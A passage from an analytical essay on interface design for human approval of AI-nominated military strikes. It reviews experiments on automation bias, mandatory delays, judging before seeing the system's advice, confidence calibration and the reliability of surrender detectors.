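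To test whether time reduces this pull, Rastogi and colleagues had 47 people predict whether students would pass a course. Participants saw ten facts about each student along with an AI's prediction. The researchers had told them that the AI was 85 percent accurate, although only 58 percent of its predictions in the test were right. The researchers had deliberately reversed eight of the 36 predictions, on cases that a trained participant had a fair chance of judging correctly. Each case stayed on the screen for 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds, and nobody could move on early.

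Participants rejected 48 percent of the reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67 percent when they had 25. They disagreed with about 10 percent of the other predictions at both durations, so the extra time does not seem to have made them more likely to disagree in general. This is the most encouraging result for a dwell time, but it rests on only 94 judgments at each duration, and the estimated effect is only just distinguishable from zero. The slots also set both a minimum and a maximum time, whereas a dwell time sets only a minimum, so participants may have improved because they were less rushed and not because they were made to wait.

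A second experiment, with 479 people, gave some participants 25 seconds when the AI's confidence was low and 10 seconds when it was high. On the low-confidence cases where the AI was wrong, they chose correctly 37.5 percent of the time, about the same as people whose time did not depend on confidence. When the screen also showed whether confidence was low or high, they reached 43.8 percent, but the experiment does not separate the effect of the longer time from that of the added information. People who had the same 25 seconds but no AI advice got 61.8 percent of these cases right, so most of the harm from the wrong advice remained despite the extra time.

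The scaled delay also made participants who did not know the reason for the longer waits agree with the AI less often, even when its confidence was high. Rastogi and colleagues suspect that the long waits made the AI look worse than it was. Approvers would probably also draw conclusions from the length of a wait, and might take a short one as a sign that the nomination is safe.

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, found what looks like the opposite. People who had longer to give a final answer after seeing the AI's suggestion were more likely to follow it. Participants did spatial reasoning and counting tasks, first answering without help, then seeing the suggestion and giving a final answer. Each phase had a time limit. The effect of a longer first phase depended on the task.

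The two results are compatible if more time makes people more willing to abandon whichever answer came first. Rastogi's participants saw the machine's prediction from the start, and with more time some of them moved away from it. Cao's participants first gave their own answer and generally kept it, but a longer second phase gave them more opportunity to switch to the machine's. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it. The experiments also measured different things. Rejecting a reversed prediction is always an improvement, while following the AI more often helps when it is right and hurts when it is wrong. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) further complicates the comparison because a deadline slightly increased overreliance when advice followed a first answer, though the study did not vary the two phases separately.

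An ordinary strike screen resembles Rastogi's arrangement, because the approver sees the nomination with its label already attached. If a force makes its approvers judge before they see the advice, most of the waiting time should come before that first judgment. A long pause after they see the advice might mainly make them more likely to abandon their own judgment in favour of the machine's.

### Getting used to the pause

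These experiments were short. Buçinca's participants answered 26 questions in about 15 minutes, whereas an approver might meet the same locked button every working day for months. Computer security is a better guide, because software has long interrupted people with warnings and confirmation boxes. People *habituate* to them, responding less with each repetition. In 2015 Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance and colleagues scanned people's brains as they looked at repeated security warnings. Activity in the areas that process images dropped sharply after only the second showing.

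In *Harder to Ignore?* (2014), Cristian Bravo-Lillo, Lorrie Cranor and colleagues tested ways to keep people from ignoring a dialog box they see often. Participants dismissed the same box repeatedly until a line of text in it changed. With an ordinary box, people became less likely to respond to the change after many repetitions. Designs that made people interact with the text remained effective. A design that only delays people would probably lose its effect, because they can wait without reading anything.

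The dialog-box experiment suggests that a viewing lock would work better than a timer on a strike screen, and that a task involving the target would work better than either. An approver might have to mark the target's hands on the latest frame, which is difficult to do without noticing whether they are raised. He could still mark them mechanically, and results from dialog boxes may not apply to blurred video of a person, but a countdown does not require him to look at the target at all.

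A mandatory wait also makes response times less useful as a measurement. Once the screen imposes a 60-second minimum, an approver who would have clicked after 8 seconds clicks after 61, and his response time looks the same as a careful colleague's. To tell them apart, the software would have to record what each approver opened and played during the minute.

### The cost in approvers

A 60-second minimum caps one approver at 60 decisions an hour. If 120 nominations arrive each hour, the force needs at least two approvers working at the same time. In general, the minimum number is

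approvers needed = nominations per hour × seconds per nomination ÷ 3,600

rounded up to a whole number. The seconds must include everything the approver does after the lock opens. If he needs another 20 seconds to record his decision and load the next case, he can handle only 45 an hour, and 120 nominations require three people.

Even these figures are too low, because they assume that nominations arrive evenly and that nobody takes a break. If 54 nominations an hour arrive at random times for one approver who spends exactly 60 seconds on each, he is busy 90 percent of the time, and standard queueing theory gives an average wait of four and a half minutes before he opens a nomination. During that wait a fighter may be wounded or surrender, or a child may walk into the frame, so after a long delay the approver needs to look again, at live footage, just before approving.

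A one-minute minimum would still be practical in many campaigns. Even at the thousand targets a day that Kurilla described, one approver on duty at a time could keep up if the targets came evenly. A five-minute minimum would require four at a time. The minimum is harder to keep at peak times, when nominations arrive together and the force has most reason to want quick approval. A commander without spare approvers must then let the queue grow, drop some nominations or shorten the wait. If the software lets him shorten it, the wait will tend to disappear when approvers are most likely to rush.

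### When a delay buys thought

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance* treats cognitive forcing as changing the time and effort a decision takes, which helps to distinguish useful delays from useless ones. Without a delay, watching the clip takes time an approver could spend on the next nomination. During a compulsory wait he can't move on, so watching takes no extra time, but it still takes more effort than staring at the countdown.

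The wait is therefore most likely to help an approver who has something relevant to look at and knows how to interpret it. Rastogi's participants had ten facts to weigh and had practised on 15 students with known results. An approver with live video, training in what surrender looks like and a minute to watch is in a similar position. One with only a still image, a label and a score may take in everything within 15 seconds and spend the other 45 waiting, which a longer timer would only prolong.

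A compulsory wait would also add time where people choose to spend the least. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) measured how long people took over a second decision after seeing an AI's suggestion. When the AI agreed with their first answer, they took 54 percent as long as when it disagreed. Deciding faster after agreement is usually sensible, but an approver and a detector can both mistake a shovel for a rifle, and then nothing on the screen prompts the approver to look again, even if a fixed delay gives him the time.

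Buçinca and her colleagues suggest using the strongest forcing designs only in the few cases where they are likely to change the decision. This would limit both delay and habituation. If one nomination in ten carried a five-minute wait and the rest took 20 seconds each, the average would be 48 seconds, so an approver could handle 75 an hour, compared with 60 under a fixed one-minute wait. But the software would have to pick the right nominations for the long wait, and it would give only 20 seconds to a man it had confidently mistaken for a fighter.

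## Judging before seeing the system's recommendation

A stricter design than a locked button withholds the system's recommendation until the approver has recorded his own judgment. A locked button makes him wait but doesn't make him form an opinion.

On such a screen, the approver first sees the raw feed with no label or score, only a plain marker on the person he is judging. He records that person's status as *lawful target*, *protected* or *cannot tell*, and can't change his answer later. Then the label, the score and the supporting intelligence appear. If they fit his answer, he goes on to approve or refuse. If they don't, the approve control stays locked until he has resolved the disagreement, perhaps by watching newer footage or passing the case to a colleague.

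Having the approver judge first reverses the usual order. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, point out that public bodies typically show officials the system's assessment first and let them confirm or modify it, so the officials never state their own judgment. Their example is RisCanvi, which rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials disagree with it about 3 percent of the time, although in one evaluation only 18 percent of the prisoners it rated as high-risk went on to reoffend.

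### Why the order should matter

The case for having approvers judge first rests on anchoring. *Bias by Necessity* (2026) tested the effect of order by asking people to estimate a quantity and showing them a possible anchor either before or after the background information. Those who saw the anchor first moved on average 51 percent of the way from it to the true value, compared with 68 percent for those who saw it afterwards. With an anchor of 20 and a true value of 100, the estimates would average about 61 and 74. *First Impressions* (2026) found a similar effect of order in product ratings. An AI summary swayed people more when they read it before other customers' reviews, while the reviews had the same influence in either position. On a strike screen, an approver who has not yet read "armed person" must work out what the man is holding, instead of looking for signs that the label is right.

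Experience only partly protects against a wrong suggestion. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study of 27 radiologists who rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82 to 46 percent among very experienced ones.

### A judgment on record in a simulated drone strike

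The best-known experiment on drone strikes and AI advice gives this design little support. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked 135 students to play the operator of an armed drone. In each of 12 trials, students saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 650 milliseconds each. Four were marked with a tick for enemies and four with a tilde for civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol. The student had to recall the symbol, choose "enemy" or "ally", and rate their confidence from 0 to 100.

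A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, then gave its opinion. It had told the students that it could make mistakes. It had not told them that it would agree with half of their answers and disagree with the other half, regardless of who was right. The student chose again, gave a second confidence rating, and then fired a missile or withdrew. The students never learned whether their answers were correct. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had shown them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike.

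Students almost always kept their answer when the robot agreed, but reversed most of their identifications when it disagreed. A second experiment, with 423 adults online and three versions of the robot, produced even more reversals.

| Outcome | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed after disagreement | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Decisions to fire or withdraw reversed after disagreement | 61.9% | 66.7% |
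| Accuracy before advice | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after disagreement | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Initial confidence when people kept their answer despite disagreement | 66 | 67 |
| Initial confidence when people reversed it | 49 | 50 |

Making the robot less humanlike hardly helped. People still reversed 65.1 percent of their identifications when a box-like machine displayed its disagreement as a line of text, which is closer to what an approver would see.

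Participants who rated themselves fairly confident in their first answer tended to keep it, but recording an answer did not stop those who doubted it from switching to the robot's. In the first experiment, those who switched were no more confident in the robot's answer than they had been in their own. Approvers are likely to be least sure about blurred or half-hidden figures, where they most need an independent judgment. More encouragingly, participants in both experiments were less ready to abandon an answer of "ally" than one of "enemy", so an approver who has recorded "protected" may be somewhat harder to sway.

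The fall in accuracy depends partly on how inaccurate the robot was. If a student is right 72 percent of the time and the robot disagrees at random, the robot is wrong in about 72 percent of the disagreements. The same readiness to switch would have improved accuracy if the robot had usually been right. Participants also had only their memory to check, because the symbol had gone, whereas an approver can replay the clip. Holbrook and colleagues say that the task does not resemble real military target identification, and their participants were lay people. No group saw the robot's advice first, so the experiment can't show whether that order would have been worse.

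Trained people may hold on to their answers more firmly. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave 236 West Point cadets 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. The cadets then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. They changed it in 14 percent of cases, compared with 23 percent for 702 civilians of similar age and education, according to the paper's summary tables. (Its text gives lower rates, 6.5 and 11.6 percent, in a similar ratio.) These rates include cases in which the adviser agreed, so they are not comparable with Holbrook's. The cadets also did better during practice, getting 77 percent right compared with the civilians' 52 percent, so they may have changed fewer answers because more of their answers were correct. Everyone in this experiment also judged before seeing the advice.

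### Comparing the two orders

*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) compared professionals who made a first judgment before seeing an AI's output with professionals who had the output from the start. Nineteen veterinary radiologists checked 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings each. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and the other eight saw it only after recording provisional diagnoses, which they could then revise.

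The AI flagged a finding when its confidence reached 60 percent, so findings just below and just above that threshold were much alike except for the flag. Radiologists who saw the flags at once identified 20 percent of the findings just below the threshold and 48 percent of those just above it. Radiologists who judged first identified 25 and 40 percent, so judging first roughly halved the effect of the flag. In a later breakdown, the order made little difference for findings that were dangerous to the animal, possibly because the radiologists took more care over those anyway.

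Judging first reduced agreement with the AI, whether the AI was right or wrong. On findings where experts seldom disagree, the radiologists who judged first were right 66 percent of the time when the AI was wrong, compared with 62 percent for the others. When the AI was right, they were right 94 percent of the time and the others 96 percent. The group was so small that either gap could be due to chance, and overall accuracy was nearly the same, at 90 and 91 percent. Judging first took no more time on average.

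Once the radiologists had committed to an answer, they rarely changed it. They revised only 70 of 10,560 answers, which was about 5 percent of the answers the AI disagreed with. They were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion about a finding the AI had not flagged. On a strike screen, this reluctance to change an answer would help an approver who had correctly recorded "protected". But if he had recorded "lawful target" and a surrender detector then raised a correct alert, it could lead him to dismiss the alert.

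Expertise and the X-ray, which stayed on the screen, probably partly explain the contrast with Holbrook's students, who gave way in most disagreements. But expertise is only a partial defence. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had made their own estimates still moved on average about halfway to the AI's figure. Their estimates were numbers, which people can shift a little without admitting a mistake.

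Agudo and colleagues found that judging before seeing the AI's assessment improved people's initial verdicts but did not reliably improve their final ones. They gave 150 lay people three criminal cases with witness statements, and the AI's assessment of the last case contradicted the statements. On that case, 66 percent of those who judged before seeing the assessment gave the right verdict, compared with 37 percent of those who judged after seeing it. Once the first group saw the wrong assessment, only 43 percent gave the right final verdict, which was not reliably better than the 34 percent among those who had seen the assessment first. A larger experiment with nine cases also found no lasting benefit.

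Few of these people adopted the AI's mistake. Of the 74 who had judged first, 10 ended up with its verdict, while 32 chose "medium probability of guilt". The equivalent on a strike screen is changing an answer from "protected" to "cannot tell". If an approver can still confirm a strike after recording "cannot tell", a wrong label can lead to a strike just by making him doubt what he saw. That answer should therefore block approval until he has better evidence, even though some valid strikes will be refused as a result.

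Fogliato and colleagues suggest asking radiologists to write down their reasons when they disagree with the AI on certain critical findings. In a strike queue, that rule would create extra work for approvers who refuse a strike. A better rule would require anyone who changes a judgment from "protected" to "lawful target" to give reasons and cite something in the footage other than the label. The log would also show how often each approver makes that change. None of these experiments tested such a rule.

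To save time, a force might show the machine's answer only when it differs from the approver's. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, tested this with 86 people who decided whether two photographs showed the same man. The AI was right 92.5 percent of the time. People who judged first accepted wrong advice in 0.9 percent of all decisions, compared with 2.12 percent when the advice appeared with the photographs. But in another 1.92 percent they had already made the same mistake as the AI, so they saw no disagreement and the error stood. Overall accuracy was no better than when the advice appeared with the photographs. Agreement between an approver and a detector should therefore not count as two independent confirmations.

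Judging first may help little when the machine is clearly better than the person. In *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 doctors to see an AI's opinion before or after giving their own on difficult cases. Doctors scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they saw it second. That difference could be chance, though the AI-first group did better on final diagnoses and next steps. The AI alone outscored doctors who used only conventional references, so doctors generally gained by using its advice. When doctors answered first, the AI received their answer together with the case, and transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its supposedly independent analysis. A force that used a language model this way would need to store the model's assessment before giving the model the approver's.

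### A nomination is already a recommendation

In the experiments, researchers could hide the machine's answer until participants had given their own. A strike screen can't fully hide it, because the approver sees a man only when the system has proposed attacking him. Removing the label and score hides the system's reasons for nominating him, but the approver still knows that it did.

The approver could reasonably take that into account. In the earlier queue of 1,000 nominations, 20 of them of protected persons, the odds are 49 to 1 that any given person is a lawful target. The footage would have to be 49 times as likely if the man is protected as if he is not to make the odds even. A clear view of raised hands might be strong enough evidence, but a blurred figure lying on the ground probably would not be. Even an approver free of automation bias therefore starts out strongly inclined to approve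 the strike.

Fogliato's radiologists had no such hint, because they answered the same 33 questions about every X-ray and the AI flagged only 11 percent of the possible findings. A force could imitate this by mixing in people whom the system had not nominated. If it added 1,000 civilians to the queue, 1,020 of the 2,000 people would be protected, and the approver could infer almost nothing from a person being on the screen. The approver would also have to make twice as many judgments.

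Approvers would soon notice, however, that the people carrying shopping were additions and the men with rifles were nominations. Among the men with rifles, the odds would be the same as before the additions. To hide the nomination of a wounded fighter, the queue would need fighters the system had not nominated, including some who were wounded or surrendering, and such footage is scarce. An approver might also record "lawful target" for someone the system had not nominated. The software must not turn that answer into a nomination, because a measure meant to protect people would then create new targets.

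When several people are in view, the approver could record a status for each of them before learning which one the system had nominated. They would all be in the same light and on the same street, so the setting would not reveal the nomination. But judging everyone takes longer than judging one person, and this method can't help when only one person is in view.

Changing the question put to the approver may also weaken the recommendation's influence. If the approver has to say what a man is doing now and whether he can still defend himself, a nomination based on his phone's link to a militia offers less of an answer to copy, and the video may contain the evidence. But this first judgment would do little to catch mistaken identity, the kind of error the Israeli officers attributed to Lavender. Someone would have to check identity separately, using the intelligence file as well as the video.

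## Displays of confidence and uncertainty

The approver eventually sees the system's label, usually with a confidence score, whether or not he judges first. Designers add the score so that he can rely on the label when it is probably right and look harder when it may be wrong. Whether this works depends on how they computed the score and how he interprets it.

### What "95% combatant" claims

A system is well *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a system labels 200 people "combatant", 100 with 95 percent confidence and 100 with 70 percent. If it is well calibrated, about 95 people in the first group and 70 in the second are combatants. If only 80 in the first group are, the system is overconfident by 15 percentage points, and an approver who trusts the stated confidence will expect 5 errors in that group when there are 20.

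Developers check calibration by grouping a system's outputs by stated confidence and comparing that confidence with the share of each group that was right. Raw scores from neural networks often fail this check. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that modern image classifiers tended to be overconfident. Dividing a network's raw outputs by a single number, chosen on data set aside for the purpose, removed much of the calibration error.

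A useful confidence figure must be well calibrated and also lower for protected persons than for lawful targets. In the queue of 1,000 nominations, where 20 of the people nominated are hors de combat, a program could print "98 percent lawful target" on every nomination. The figure would be perfectly calibrated, because 980 of the 1,000 are lawful targets, but it would not help the approver find the other 20.

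A label such as "95% combatant" describes only the person's identity, so it can be correct even when the strike is unlawful. A fighter who has dropped his rifle and raised his hands is still a combatant, but attacking him is unlawful. If the software used his phone to match him to a militia's membership list, its confidence will stay at 95 percent while he surrenders, because surrendering doesn't change the match. A clearer screen would show identity and present status separately, as in "Identity: combatant, 95%. Present status: not assessed."

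A high identity score might also affect how the approver interprets the video. Bryant's (2009) summary of Canadian defence research, *Combat Identification (15au)*, describes an experiment in which 28 reservists patrolled a simulated village. When their instructions warned of a general threat, they reported hostile people more often. They also mistook friendly or neutral people for enemies more often, though this effect was marginal.

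### Case confidence, track record and gaps in the view

A single percentage can hide the difference between three things an approver might want to know. The first is the system's confidence in this case, which depends on the latest pixels or signals and may change from frame to frame. The second is how reliable the system has been in similar conditions, such as at dusk, through a thermal camera, or with a moving target. The third is what the system could not observe, for example because a man's hands were out of view or the newest image was 12 seconds old.

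A detector's score, its record in similar conditions and how much the image shows can conflict. The detector may give a high score to a clear image of a man at dusk, although it has often been wrong at dusk. Or it may have a good record and give a high score, but have only a view of the man's back. If the software combines all three into "87%", the approver can't tell whether to wait for a better angle or distrust the detector.

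To measure reliability in similar conditions, a force would have to use trials, exercises or planted test cases, and it may have few that match. If the detector was right in 11 of 12 trials at dusk, the screen could show 92 percent, but its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to nearly 100 percent. Showing "11 of 12" instead would make that uncertainty easier to see. The record also applies only to the software version tested, so an update can make it obsolete.

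Gaps in the view are easier to report, since software can record the age of an image or the time since the hands were last visible without having to recognise surrender. Reporting them also helps the approver decide what to do next, such as asking for another angle if the hands are out of view.

*A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* (2022) distinguishes imprecise evidence about an object from doubt about which object the evidence belongs to, which matters when two people walk close together and the tracker may swap them. It also distinguishes conflict between sources from ignorance of what the possible identities are. Unlike an ordinary percentage, a transferable belief model can assign belief to a group of identities without dividing it among them, or to the possibility that none of them fits.

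However, each extra item takes time to read. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, supports interfaces that reveal more of how an AI reached its output, but warns that the added complexity can compromise human control. This is a reason for a strike screen to always show the age of the image and whether the hands are visible, and to keep most other details one click away.

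### When most alerts are false

Suppose a force adds a surrender and incapacity detector to the queue of 1,000 nominations, in which 20 people are hors de combat and therefore protected. The detector correctly flags 16 of them (80 percent) and wrongly flags 49 of the 980 lawful targets (5 percent). The chance that a flagged person is protected is therefore 16 in 65, or about 25 percent. Of the 935 people it does not flag, 4 are protected, or about 0.4 percent.

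The same result follows from Bayes' rule. Before any alert, the odds that a person is protected are 1 to 49. An alert is 16 times as likely for a protected person as for a lawful target (80 percent divided by 5 percent), so an alert raises the odds to 16 to 49.

An approver who has learned that the detector "catches 80 percent" may think that an alert is 80 percent likely to be right. He has confused the share of protected people who trigger an alert with the share of alerts that concern protected people. He will soon learn from experience that alerts are less reliable than he thought, but he may then trust them too little. For about one approver in four, the first five alerts will all be false. He may then treat alerts as a nuisance to clear, even though a person who triggers one is 12 times as likely as usual to be protected.

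The approver can also misread the absence of an alert. Without one, the risk that the target is a protected person falls from 2 percent to 0.4 percent, but across the whole queue 4 protected people still produce no alert. If approvers stop looking for surrender whenever there is no alert, all 4 may die. Approvers are unlikely to discover this themselves, because more than 99 percent of targets without an alert are not protected, and protected people are rare enough to miss even without a detector.

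A designer can make alerts more believable by requiring stronger evidence before the detector raises one. Suppose false alarms then fall to 1 percent but the detector catches only 60 percent of protected people. An alert would be right about 55 percent of the time, so approvers would probably take it more seriously, but the detector would miss 8 protected people instead of 4. The more sensitive setting is better if approvers reliably look again when they get an alert. Checking all of its 65 alerts at two minutes each would take a little over two hours, or about 8 seconds per nomination in the queue.

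The meaning of an alert also changes with the battle. If a unit is collapsing and 20 percent of the people nominated are hors de combat, the same detector gives very different odds:

| Among 1,000 nominations | 2% hors de combat | 20% hors de combat |
|---|---|---|
| Protected people flagged | 16 of 20 | 160 of 200 |
| Lawful targets flagged | 49 of 980 | 40 of 800 |
| Chance of protection after an alert | 25% | 80% |
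| Chance of protection after silence | 0.4% | 5% |

An approver who learned in a quiet month to dismiss alerts would now be wrong to do so four times out of five. Even when no alert appeared, one person in 20 would be protected, a higher share than among all people in the quiet month. A fixed "25%" beside every alert would be far too low during a collapse, when the figure matters most, and the software may have no reliable way to detect that a collapse has begun.

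### Telling soldiers how reliable the aid is

The combat experiments most relevant to this problem concern a device for preventing friendly fire. A unit on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. If no reply comes, the person may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend without a working transponder. The soldier then has to judge what the missing reply means, as an approver does when a surrender detector raises no alert.

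Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) tested whether it helps to tell people how reliable this feedback is. According to Bryant, participants in the simulated task had difficulty estimating its reliability. When the researchers told them the true figure, they trusted and relied on the device more appropriately.

The researchers used signal detection theory to define appropriate reliance. They calculated the best threshold for shooting, given the proportion of enemies and the payoffs for each outcome, and compared it with the threshold each participant used. Suppose 80 percent of the people who send no reply are enemies, and shooting a friend and sparing an enemy count as equally bad. The soldier should shoot unless what he sees is more than four times as likely for a friend as for an enemy.

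That threshold depends on the payoffs used to set it. If shooting a friend counts as 20 times as bad as sparing an enemy, the same soldier should shoot only when what he sees is more than five times as likely with an enemy as with a friend. A reliability figure doesn't measure how much worse a miss is than a false refusal, so without guidance each approver will decide that for himself.

Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011) put reliability information on the display. One version used a graphic that broke up and dimmed as reliability fell, and another showed reliability as a proportion. They also compared showing reliability and the target's identity together with showing them separately. Bryant reports that the degrading graphic improved sensitivity, and that showing identity and reliability together led to more appropriate reliance. On a strike screen, the words "armed person" could fade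 or break up when the detector is unreliable, so that the approver can't read the label without noticing that it is uncertain.

These results come from simulations. In another experiment in the series, small changes to how the device was activated and how it gave feedback affected participants' trust in it, but generally not their reliance on it. Participants had to tell friend from enemy, so the experiments did not test whether any of these displays would help someone recognise an enemy who has surrendered.

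### Confidence that changes with the case

An operator who knows only a system's overall reliability has little indication of which outputs to doubt. In *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had thirty instructor pilots each fly 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with a neural network helping them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Half the pilots knew only the system's overall reliability, while the other half also saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

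The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer stalls caused by icing and estimated the system's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work. These results strongly support showing confidence case by case, since the pilots were skilled and the task was realistic. But a pilot who chooses the wrong response feels the aircraft react and can correct the mistake, while an approver may get no such sign after a strike and can't reverse it.

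Varying an aid's stated confidence had a less welcome effect in a simulated search for military targets. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors* (2009), showed 41 students imitation radar images for one second each. An aid then reported 75, 50 or 25 percent confidence that the image contained a hidden enemy target. The aid was perfectly calibrated, meaning that a target was present in exactly that share of the images given each figure. On some trials the students had no aid.

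| Aid's stated confidence | "Target present" answers, clear images | False alarms, clear images | False alarms, poor images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 77% | 63% | 81% |
| 50% | 52% | 40% | 58% |
| 25% | 34% | 26% | 41% |
| No aid | not shown | 36% | 57% |

With clear images, the students' overall answers followed the aid's confidence closely, which looks like successful calibration. But when the aid was 75 percent confident and no target was there, they reported one 63 percent of the time, compared with 36 percent without the aid. Spain and Bliss compare this to automation bias. Following the aid may also have been partly sensible, since a target was more likely when its confidence was high. Few of the high-confidence images had no target, so the total number of false alarms at 75 percent was no higher than at 25 percent.

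Accurate confidence scores can reduce errors overall and still make the system's most confident mistakes harder to catch. This is a problem in strike confirmation, where a protected person whom the system confidently labels a lawful target is safer if the approver ignores the score.

The aid's reputation also influenced the students. Half of them worked with an "expert" aid that had supposedly excelled in tests, and the others with an obsolete "novice" aid. Both aids gave the same confidence figures. When the image was poor and the aid's stated confidence was 50 percent, students reported a target that was not there 68 percent of the time with the expert and 58 percent with the novice. On clear images, the aid's reputation made no significant difference. An approver may likewise be influenced most by a system's reputation when the video is too poor to judge for himself.

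Using a confidence display does not guarantee better performance. In one simulated task of managing uncrewed vehicles, people slowed down and relied less on advice when the displayed confidence was low, but overall they performed no better than people who saw no confidence information.

*Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that people followed an overconfident AI too often and an underconfident one too seldom, and had trouble detecting without help that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated. Helping them recognise this reduced misplaced reliance, but also made them distrust the AI and reject useful advice. A force therefore can't display raw confidence scores and rely on a warning in the manual to compensate for their errors.

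### What the West Point cadets responded to

The best evidence on how future officers respond to claims of confidence comes from the aircraft experiment that Kahn and colleagues ran with West Point cadets and civilians. Participants had at most 10 seconds per aircraft to compare its wing taper, wing-tip shape and tail shape with a guide. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did five easier rounds and five harder ones in which one of the features could be completely hidden.

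Half of the advice from the supposed AI or human analyst came with a high-confidence statement that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training to identify airplanes under these conditions". The low-confidence statement was that testing and training were still in progress. Participants never saw a probability for the aircraft in front of them, so the experiment concerns claims about a system's track record and can't show how officers would respond to a score that changes with each nomination.

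Cadets changed their answer in 8.5 percent of cases after high-confidence advice and 4.6 percent after low-confidence advice, a statistically significant difference. The paper reports two sets of switching rates, and these figures come from the lower set. Whether the adviser was an AI or a human made little difference to the cadets. The civilians hardly responded to the adviser's stated confidence, switching in 11.7 percent of cases after high-confidence advice and 11.4 percent after low-confidence advice, although the larger sample of 9,000 adults from which they came did switch more after high-confidence advice.

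Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Preferring a tested system to an untested one is sensible, but the researchers randomised whether the advice was right, so advice from the supposedly well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the rest. The cadets had no way to know this. Their response shows that they took the claim about testing into account, and they would presumably have done the same with a contractor's exaggerated claim.

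The cadets were also less likely than the civilians to switch to a wrong answer from the AI. The paper gives two figures for this, both from the easier rounds, and they have different denominators:

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice, as a share of all trials with AI advice | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Adjusted estimate for trials in which the AI's advice was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

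The lower figures include trials in which the AI was right, so nobody could have followed wrong advice. The 8.3 percent figure is more informative for strike confirmation because it describes what happens when the AI is wrong. Its margin of error runs from 4.4 to 12.1 percent. The figure still understates overreliance, since a cadet who had already made the same mistake as the AI and kept his answer does not count as having switched.

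The paper also reports that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of trials. This probably overstates their reluctance to follow an AI. The number of trials is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that the design would produce, so the 45 percent seems to include people who were already right and had no reason to change their answer.

The gap between cadets and civilians remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, age, sex, trust in AI and experience with it. Military education may explain the gap, but the researchers acknowledge that they can't prove the cause. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. The experiment also did not measure errors of omission, because nobody could revise an answer without first receiving advice, so it doesn't show whether cadets would keep looking after a surrender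 detector raised no alert.

### Scenes unlike the training data

A confidence figure is most trustworthy for cases like those the developers used to train and test the system. Little footage of surrender exists, and it may not cover every form, since a person may surrender to a drone by kneeling, waving a shirt or walking towards it.

The way many classifiers calculate confidence makes this worse. The network gives each label a raw output, and a formula called *softmax* turns the outputs into percentages:

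confidence in one label = e^(its output) ÷ the sum of e^(output) over all labels

If a model's outputs for "armed person", "unarmed person" and "vehicle" are 4, 1 and 0, its confidence in "armed person" is about 94 percent. Outputs of 14, 11 and 10 give the same figure, because only the differences between them matter. The percentages must add up to 100 across the listed labels, so a wounded man lying beside his rifle may fit none of the three well and still get a high score for "armed person" if that label fits much better than the others. Adding "surrendering" to the list helps only if the developers have enough varied examples to train the model on that label.

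Confidence scores corrected on familiar footage can still be unreliable on unfamiliar footage. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (2019), Ovadia, Fertig and colleagues tested several methods on data increasingly different from the training data. Calibration generally worsened as the difference grew, and a correction that worked on familiar data did not reliably work on the changed data. Combining several separately trained networks worked best. Disagreement among the networks could warn the approver, but networks trained on the same footage may all make the same mistake.

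An overall calibration test can miss the failure. Suppose a system gives 1,000 people a 95 percent score for "may be attacked", and this is correct for 950 of them. The system passes the test, but the 50 errors could include all 20 people who were hors de combat. To find this out, testers would have to check calibration separately for people who are surrendering or wounded.

Software can also try to detect unfamiliar scenes and replace the percentage with a warning such as "few comparable examples". *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* likewise argues that an identification system should convey ignorance as well as uncertainty to its users. The software will still miss some unfamiliar scenes. It may not distinguish a badly wounded man propped against a wall with his rifle in his lap from any other armed man, and the screen would then show a high score and no warning.

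## Checklists for surrender and incapacity

When a detector gives a high score to a wounded man with a rifle in his lap, the approver has to notice the wound. A checklist of what to look for can help, and it works best when its questions are about things the approver can see. The approver can answer "Where are his hands?" from the screen, and someone else can check the answer against the footage later. "Is this person hors de combat?" is a worse question because it requires a legal conclusion and is easy to answer no out of habit.

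### Questions an approver can answer from a screen

The list below is an illustration based on the categories in Article 41. No military is publicly known to use one like it.

| Question | Possible answers | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
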